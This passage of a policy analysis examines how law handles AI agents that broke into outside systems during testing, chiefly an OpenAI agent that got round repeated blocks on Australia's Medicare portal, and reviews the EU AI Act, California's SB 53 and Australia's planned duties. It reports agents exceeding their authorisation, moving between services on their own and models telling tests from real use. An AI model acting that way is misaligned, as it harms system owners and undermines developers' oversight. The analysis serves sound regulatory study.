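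Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues that an agent's autonomy always starts with the tasks, passwords and tools that a person gives it. He thinks much of what looks like independence is an agent filling gaps in its instructions, Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports. He sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits the Medicare facts quite well. An old server had a flaw, the agent lacked the safeguards of public models, and nobody was watching closely enough.

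Walsh's remedy suits a hacking test, which doesn't need the public internet, but not the Medicare task, which consisted of looking things up online. OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of websites or restricted it to a list of approved pages, but the test would then have revealed less about how the agent behaves in ordinary use. Developers face this trade-off with any agent meant for web research, and customers can't avoid it by disconnecting the agent from the internet.

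GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, gives some support to each view. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. OpenAI found the fault in tests before release, which is what good engineering should achieve. Yet it had known about the problem since at least July and had not solved it in its newest model.

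An engineering failure can also be a warning, so the two views overlap. The disagreement is about whether fixes will keep pace with the models' growing abilities. It would help to measure how often successive models take unsanctioned actions in the same set-up and how long their developers take to notice. No developer appears to publish both figures regularly.

### How likely the worst case is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single probability for loss of control, and its judgement that systems lacked the necessary abilities rests on evidence up to December 2025. According to the report, models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a clean test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

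Some of the necessary abilities have clearly improved since then. The British tests on simulated networks show that agents can now carry out long attacks without help. At Hugging Face, the system the agents used to direct the attack moved between public services on its own, according to the company's account quoted by Scientific American. Even so, none of the published accounts describes an agent that its developer tried and failed to stop. The report's conclusion about outright loss of control still seems right for 2026, though some of its evidence is out of date.

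Sceptics can add that escape would be hard to sustain, because a frontier model needs a great deal of specialised hardware. A copy running elsewhere would need somebody's computers and money, and using either could expose it. If people supply everything an agent depends on, as Degioanni says, they can also withdraw that support.

This is a good argument against the more dramatic scenarios, but it depends on people knowing there is something to take back. For nearly eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the Medicare access. No harm resulted because the agent did not stay on the server. A more capable agent could have stayed there unnoticed for the same period. The sceptics' case is therefore only as strong as the monitoring, which developers can improve but existing law seldom requires.

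### What the unauthorised access offence requires

The nearest existing crime in Australia is unauthorised access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove three things:

1. A person caused unauthorised access to, or modification of, data protected by an access control system.
2. The person intended to cause it.
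3. The person knew that it was unauthorised.

The first is probably the easiest in the Medicare case. Under the Code, a person causes access by contributing substantially to it, and OpenAI's staff built the agent, set it running and gave it a connection. A defence lawyer might argue that a badly configured server did not really restrict the files. But Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way round.

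The second and third concern a person's state of mind. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act, because punishment can be severe and society mostly reserves it for deliberate wrongdoing. Without this requirement, a student who clicked a link and landed on a confidential page an agency had left open would be a criminal. The rule works well when people operate computers directly, because whoever types the commands generally knows what they are for.

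When an AI agent is used for an intrusion, a person gives the instruction but a program carries it out. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted by Information Age, calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so the law cannot attribute intent or knowledge to it. A prosecutor must instead prove that a person or company had the intent or knowledge, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Good Ancestors identified the same weakness in August 2025, ten months before the Medicare access.

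American law has a similar problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional or knowing access without authorisation. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, describes a potential loophole for a company that says it had no idea what its program would do, and calls for prosecutors to test it in court.

### Who could be charged

The employee who set the Medicare task is an unlikely defendant. That person wanted published statistics and had no reason to want a break-in.

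The engineers who gave the agent internet access without the usual safeguards may have been careless. Some may even have been reckless, which under the Code means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. But the section 478.1 offence requires intention and knowledge, so recklessness is not enough. An engineer who thought the agent might break into something would probably have to be acquitted, but a conviction would be possible if the engineer thought it would break in and accepted that.

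Prosecuting the company is more likely to succeed. The Code allows a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company that expressly or tacitly permitted an offence, and a prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company's culture tolerated breaking the law. Internal messages could be decisive. If they showed that managers knew in June that agents were forcing their way into outside systems and let the runs continue, a prosecutor would have a case. If nobody at the company checked what the agents were doing, the case would be much weaker, so a developer with poor monitoring may be safer from prosecution than one with good monitoring.

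It gets harder to plead ignorance after each incident. Under the Code, a person also intends a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. If a developer makes N runs and each has a chance p of an unauthorised break-in, the expected number of break-ins is

N × p.

If each of a billion runs had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking into a system, the expected number of break-ins would be 1,000. Both numbers are only illustrative, but OpenAI did review billions of runs. A developer at that scale could be practically certain that some run would break into a system, without knowing which run or which system. A prosecutor might argue that such certainty amounts to intention. No Australian court appears to have decided whether it does in a case about AI agents, and judges may well hesitate to convict anyone on a statistical forecast.

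A person who learns of an intrusion while it is happening and lets it continue would be in a much worse position, because they would know about it and could stop it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found out only long after the access had ended. Its four weeks of silence after finding out were not part of the access offence, and no separate law required it to disclose the access. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the parliamentary inquiry that notifying victims was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law making it compulsory.

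Walsh wants OpenAI prosecuted and its officers held accountable. A trial would at least produce a ruling on what the offence covers, but a conviction looks unlikely on the public evidence.

### No reported crime and no ruling

Some coverage treated the matter as settled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary compiled partly by AI, says the agent accessed Medicare data "without breaking any current law" but cites no legal authority for this.

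In a written answer to Kate Chaney, an independent MP, the Australian Federal Police said it "has not received a formal report of crime" and had not begun a criminal investigation, Information Age reports. It added that it saw no need for further action at that stage. The answer does not establish that OpenAI's conduct was lawful, because without an investigation the police have not gathered the evidence about intent and knowledge needed to decide whether it was.

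Ministers did not settle the question either. In September Marles said that the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and the task force was to look into them. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, and he did not answer directly. The review may have reached a view, but its findings remain unpublished. According to the public record, nobody formally reported a crime, nobody investigated one and no court has ruled.

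Hugging Face, by contrast, reported its break-in to police before it knew whose agents were responsible. A company has an obvious reason to go to the police when it doesn't know who broke in. By the time Services Australia confirmed the flaw, it already knew the intruder belonged to a large American company that was offering technical help, and the government hoped to work with that company. Victims in that position may often prefer a briefing to an investigation. If they do, courts will rarely get to test the criminal law, however it is worded.

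### Negligence and defective products

Civil law is more promising in that a claimant in negligence does not have to prove intent. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, and so caused damage. After the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly argue that an agent breaking into an outside system was unforeseeable. The N × p calculation also helps a claimant more than a prosecutor, because negligence requires foreseeability rather than certainty.

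Official guidance can help a court decide what precautions were reasonable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to monitor the agents they use, set alerts for unauthorised behaviour and have a way to halt the agents. A developer that ignored this advice would have to explain why. But the directorate published it on 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare access, so it is a better guide to the precautions courts might expect in future incidents than in that one.

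Under California's law AB 316, a developer or user sued over harm caused by AI cannot argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously, as Common Dreams explains. The defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable.

Proving damage is the main obstacle to a negligence claim in the Medicare case, because a near miss carries little weight in negligence law, even if it reveals a serious danger. Services Australia had to investigate, close the portal and move its data, but nobody was injured and the figures were not sensitive. Australian courts are cautious about compensating purely financial loss, and a government that already planned to replace an old system would struggle to show how much of the cost was OpenAI's fault.

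Product liability helps even less. Consumer law's safety rules cover AI products, as the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) states. Those rules make a manufacturer liable when a defective product it has supplied injures someone or damages personal property. OpenAI had not supplied the model to anyone. It was unreleased and being tested internally, and the victim, a government agency, had not bought it. The same reasoning applies to Hugging Face and to any agent that escapes before release.

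Privacy law also leaves a gap. Australian organisations must report serious breaches of personal information, but the duty falls on whoever holds the information, and the Medicare agent accessed no personal information.

| Law | Whom it binds | When the duty starts | Who enforces it | Result in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access offence | Everyone | When a person knowingly causes the access | Police and prosecutors | No crime reported, no known intent |
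| Negligence | Anyone who owes the victim a duty of care | When harm is foreseeable, though a claim needs damage | The victim, in court | Little damage to claim for |
| Product liability | Manufacturers of goods | At supply | Mostly injured people, in court | Model not supplied to anyone |
| Data breach reporting | Holders of personal information | After a serious breach | The privacy regulator | No personal information reached |

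The table lists no sector regulators because, as in the Hugging Face case, they had no deployed application to examine. The agent was researching health spending, but that did not make it a medical device.

These laws could do more after a worse incident. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, their families could sue, police would investigate, and consumer law might apply if the model had been released. A court can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is harmed, but the person seeking the order needs evidence of the danger, and for an unreleased model the company holds that evidence.

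These laws handle full loss of control worst, because neither compensation nor punishment gives anyone a way to stop a system that is still running. It would help if developers monitored their agents as they work, could halt them, and quickly warned outsiders when one escapes their control. None of the four laws directly requires any of this before harm occurs.

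## Which binding laws already apply to the models themselves

A few laws require developers to act before anyone is harmed. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding. California and South Korea also have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training, at least in part, to define which models or companies they cover.

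### Which models the EU Act covers

The AI Act regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of their use. The chapter's duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties fall on the "provider" that puts a model on the EU market, usually the developer.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, on its own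 initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, which helps cover small models that turn out to be unusually capable.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

1. evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. report serious incidents
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and tampering.

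Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what result would be too dangerous. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

### What the Code requires on the three risks

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess all three risks discussed here, as well as harmful manipulation. Its weapons category covers models that make an attack easier to carry out or more destructive. Its cyber category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including automated discovery of flaws. The chapter lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes of loss of control.

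For each risk, the signatory works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and judges the result against criteria it has set in advance. It must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, and it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. This process closely resembles the companies' own safety frameworks and shares their weakness, since the developer largely decides what counts as acceptable. But here a public authority can read the developer's reasoning and challenge it.

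Article 55 is binding whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code. A signatory can rely on the Code to show compliance, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone. In a dispute with a company that hasn't signed, the Commission would therefore have to argue from the short text of Article 55.

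Interpretations already differ on whether the Act requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that it obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Schwab and colleagues read the rules as less strict. The Code makes external evaluation the norm but allows exceptions, for instance if a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, so Virkkunen's claim seems somewhat too strong.

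### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines. If T is the provider's worldwide annual turnover, the maximum fine is the larger of

€15 million and 0.03 × T.

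The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission's testing works. The Commission can demand the same access that a provider's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and the machines that host it. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months. This requirement partly addresses the complaint that developers pay the people who evaluate them.

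The same regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. This is a strong power, but developers don't need a licence to release a model, so the Commission has to find the problem in time.

### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mainly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published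 detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

The agent break-ins then became the Commission's first hard case. On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio. She cited incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Within days, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

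On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A reporting duty evidently does little if the developer has not noticed what its agents did.

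Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 4 December 2026, no fine or order against a developer over any of the three risks appears to be public.

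The AI Office may also be short of people. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is at least four times as many, though the two figures may count different jobs.

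Outsiders can make up for some of this. The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The manufacturer of a heart monitor, for example, could complain if the model's developer withheld information the Act requires it to share.

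### Biological models outside the definition

The Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that this leaves out some models that could help with biological weapons. Their example is ESM3, a protein-design model that takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function from a user and fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation.

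The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not settle whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law) suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and broad training should count, and the smallest version of the protein model ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Another recital gives text, audio, images and video as examples of what general-purpose models generate, which suggests that a biology model might not count.

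The Commission's guidelines resolve the doubt by leaving biological models out. Under their usual test, a model is covered if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates protein sequences, so it seems to fail this test. This is odd, because the Act's criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways to cover these models without amending the Act. The Commission could treat protein and DNA sequences as languages, or it could use an exception in the guidelines for models that fail the usual test but still show significant generality. The first option seems strained. The guidelines refer to language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and Qureshi and colleagues take that to mean human language.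 The exception looks more promising. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission designate ESM3 directly and also revise the guidelines.

The version of ESM3 that anyone can download may also fall below the threshold for computing power. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, while Hopkins gives 10^24 for the largest. Hopkins is probably right. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

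C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, C is about 6.5 × 10^21, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold. If so, dropping the language test would bring in the largest ESM3, which users reach through a filtered service, but perhaps not the small version that has no such filter.

It is also unclear how dangerous these models are. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and unsupported by experiments, and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The tools mostly help people who already know biology. This limits the number of potential attackers, but those who remain include the trained scientists whom DNA screening is least likely to stop.

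### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later retraining. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

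The law is unusual in naming all three risks in the statute itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
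- carries out a cyber attack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's second item might not cover a hacker who closely supervises an agent, even if the agent does most of the work. The damage threshold is also very high, and the access to Australia's Medicare portal fell far below it.

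A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of the risk from using models internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

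SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises enforceable, but leaves the company to write them. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses the unannounced revisions Zhu found, at least in the document the law covers. A company can still weaken its commitments openly. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its firm promise to pause.

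The penalty may also be too small to matter much on its own. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would bring bad publicity, but delaying an important release could easily cost more than the fine.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state has since amended it to follow California's law closely. The act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

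New York also creates an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office could matter more than the higher penalty because the department is used to dealing with the same companies year after year, whereas an attorney general mostly acts after something has gone wrong. But the office will have to recruit people who understand frontier models.

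Illinois addresses frontier developers in SB 315. The largest developers already have to comply with California's law, so another state's law adds protection only if it requires more, such as tests by an outside evaluator, or covers companies that California's law leaves out.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

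The Act does not name biological weapons, cyber attack or loss of control. Schwab and colleagues found that its risk duties refer to broader concerns such as public health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights and financial stability. An engineered virus threatens public health, so a sensible developer would assess the risk. But a less careful developer could more easily argue that it has complied without testing whether its model helps with weapons.

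The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for breaches such as ignoring an order to correct a violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, compliance therefore depends on companies wanting a good relationship with the ministry.

### Thresholds based on computing power and revenue

The table compares the four laws as of 4 December 2026.

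| Law | Main threshold | Are the three risks named? | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Yes, in the Code of Practice | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties | Yes | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
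| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, with other criteria | No | 30 million won | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines on hold |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others, so its law can cover a model well before California's does. As computing becomes cheaper, any fixed threshold will also cover more models. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would divert regulators from the most dangerous systems. They add that states may count training operations differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another with the same threshold.

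They also describe a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model that falls below the threshold but might be more dangerous than the old one. The EU could designate the new model if it was general-purpose, but a law with only a fixed threshold would not cover it until the legislature changed the threshold.

California's revenue test exempts companies with low revenue from the heavier duties in SB 53. It resembles the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, but their sample rule measures spending on AI development instead of revenue. A new laboratory could raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before selling anything. SB 53 would not require it to have a safety framework, though it would still have some duties, such as publishing basic information about a released model.

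### US federal law and the states

No federal statute appears to require developers to test frontier models for the three risks or to limit any risks they find. The White House Accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues, but it is voluntary. The federal laws on weapons, pathogens and computer crime mostly bind people other than the developers.

President Trump has also tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 he signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order he told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

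An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. That is harder when Congress has passed no rules on frontier safety. Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have set SB 53 aside.

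A federal law could replace the state laws without weakening protection, for example by requiring independent tests and giving a national agency the power to act on the results. But if it overrode the state laws without imposing comparable duties, the only remaining constraints on American developers would be EU and South Korean law and the developers' own promises.

### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

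An August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues shows that few other governments have gone this far. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched for official texts in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They included a document if it defined general-purpose models or a similar class, or responded to risks specific to such models. They always counted loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as such risks.

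The researchers then extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found no provision, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

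Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the 382 provisions across 101 instruments are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Governments define it more often in guidance and strategies, where a vague definition would matter less. Only the EU has binding rules on all four subjects that apply across the economy.

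Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and only six are in binding law. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's Act as such a duty. That article mainly concerns certification, which it encourages companies to seek, so the abstract seems closer to the truth. South Korean law still requires some developers to assess risks, but they could do that without the kind of testing the EU requires.

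Schwab and colleagues found even less on the three risks. Eleven risk-assessment provisions mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and eleven mention loss of control. Those that apply before release all come from the EU, except for a voluntary one from Singapore. The study found one prohibition on such weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. Only four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in New South Wales and one in India.

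Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has the authority to act on its findings.

### What the study leaves out

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. The sample excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. The study also leaves out court decisions, companies' voluntary commitments and most laws that don't mention AI, so a country's strict pathogen controls may not count. The 22 per cent figure therefore measures how much AI-specific text is binding, not how well people are protected.

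Counting provisions also gives a sweeping duty and a minor one equal weight, and doesn't show whether anyone enforces them. The researchers acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the EU Act, which makes the EU's good result less surprising. They found the same pattern when they reran the main analysis without twelve instruments that define only generative AI. The finding that binding duties on developers are rare also fits what the individual laws require, so it is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

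### Which risks depend on promises alone

In the table, a binding duty on the developer means that a law requires the developer to assess or reduce the risk before harm occurs. "Duty on others only" covers laws that bind other parties, such as criminals, laboratories and operators of essential services. General offences count as duties on others because they seldom apply to a developer with no criminal purpose.

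| Jurisdiction | Bioweapons assistance | Autonomous cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding duty on the developer, though probably not for specialised biological models | Binding duty on the developer | Binding duty on the developer |
| California | Binding duty on the developer | Binding duty on the developer, for attacks without meaningful human oversight | Binding duty on the developer |
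| New York | Duty on others only until 1 January 2027, then binding on the developer | Duty on others only until 1 January 2027, then binding on the developer | Voluntary commitments only until 1 January 2027, then binding on the developer |
| South Korea | Binding duty on the developer, in general terms | Binding duty on the developer, in general terms | Binding duty on the developer, in general terms |
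| US federal law | Duty on others only | Duty on others only | Voluntary commitments only |
| Britain | Duty on others only | Duty on others only | Voluntary commitments only |
| Australia, before its planned law | Duty on others only | Duty on others only | Voluntary commitments only |
| Japan | Duty on others only | Duty on others only | Voluntary commitments only |

Loss of control is the risk most often covered only by voluntary commitments, because it involves no laboratory to license and often no criminal to punish. In Britain, Australia and Japan, other laws make biological and cyber attacks harder, but developers still decide whether their models will help with them.

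People in those countries may benefit from duties imposed elsewhere, since a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite a disagreement about how far this goes. One view is that companies can give Europeans fuller documents and everyone else the minimum. The other is that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, which would make them expensive to remove for other markets. The second view is more convincing for safeguards built in during training than for filters, which a company can adjust by country. Even if the safeguards spread, the EU Act gives British and Australian authorities no right to see the test results or to object when the developer changes the safeguards.

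## What mandatory guardrails could require

Australia has drawn up mandatory guardrails for AI twice. The first set appeared in September 2024 in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. It noted that Australia had few rules on how companies develop AI, although it had such rules for gene and nuclear technology. The government could add the guardrails to existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match, or pass one AI Act for the whole economy. It did none of these, and dropped the guardrails in December 2025.

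The Prime Minister and three other ministers announced the second set, which contains six duties, on 10 November 2026. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, the duties will apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government will propose a new regulator to enforce them.

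| Subject | Guardrails proposed in September 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks | Identify and manage serious risks |
| Security | Protect AI systems and manage data quality | Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment |
| Testing | Test, monitor after release, and certify compliance | Allow independent evaluation |
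| Incidents | No separate guardrail | Notify the government rapidly |
| Governance | Publish an accountability process | Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks |
| Human control | Make sure people can oversee the system and step in | Not listed |
| People affected | Tell users about AI, and let people challenge its use or results | Not listed |
| Supply chain | Share information with other firms that build on or use the system | Not listed |
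| Records | Keep records so that outsiders can check compliance | Not listed |
| Later changes | No separate guardrail | Respond to updated standards and rules |

Several of the 2024 guardrails suit decisions about individuals. Someone refused a loan by a program needs to know that a program was involved and how to object, but an appeals process does not protect anyone from a virus. The ministers' omission of human control, the guardrail most relevant to loss of control, is harder to explain. A duty to manage serious risks may cover it, though a clear statement in the law would be safer. The omission of the supply chain also matters to power and water companies, which must assess risks from their suppliers and need the developer's test results to do so.

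### From recommendations to a bill

On the same day the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review of the Medicare incident. Recommendation 3, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so the government could comply without requiring any reports. The ministers went further by announcing a notification duty. They have not done so on criminal law, where recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider options with the police and other agencies. iTnews reports that the Home Affairs department has also ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find settings that an AI agent could exploit.

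Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence influenced the plan more directly. It wrote to the Prime Minister on 12 October, and each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter, according to Piper Alderman. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies. Dynamic Business covered the committee's final report on 24 November in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report makes 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

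As of 4 December 2026, none of this is law, and no draft of the Australian AI Standards appears to be public. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not said when the rules would start, how large the penalties would be or how it would decide which companies are covered. The EU's duties on developers had already applied for more than a year when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

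### Risk assessment

A duty to assess risk would require developers to identify how their models could cause serious harm, test for the abilities involved, and decide how to respond to the results. It can cover all three risks, though not equally well. For cyber offence, evaluators can run an agent on a simulated network and have a result within a day. A proper trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes months, so for biological weapons developers mostly have to rely on written tests and expert opinion. Tests for loss of control are the least reliable, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

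British MPs heard evidence that supports such a duty. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law reports that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The MPs want ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute to provide technical evidence, and a regulator to enforce the decisions. This seems the right division of work, because how much epidemic risk the public should bear is a political question that a company's engineers have no special claim to answer.

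An assessment can become a formality if the developer chooses the pass mark after seeing the result. Outsiders could not tell, for example, what result would have led Anthropic to decide that Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. A regulator could require developers to file their pass marks before testing starts. This would cost very little, and a developer that wanted to release a model that had failed would have to explain why.

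### Security at every stage

A developer has to protect the model's parameters from theft and keep its own AI agents inside the environments where it trains and tests them. Preventing theft matters most for reducing the risk of bioweapons and cyber attacks, while containing agents matters most for reducing the risk of loss of control.

The Australian duty would apply at every stage of development and deployment, which is probably its most useful feature. The break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's three victims all happened while developers were training or testing models, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them. According to Xinhua, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the committee that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. A legal duty would have required that sort of control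 before the incident.

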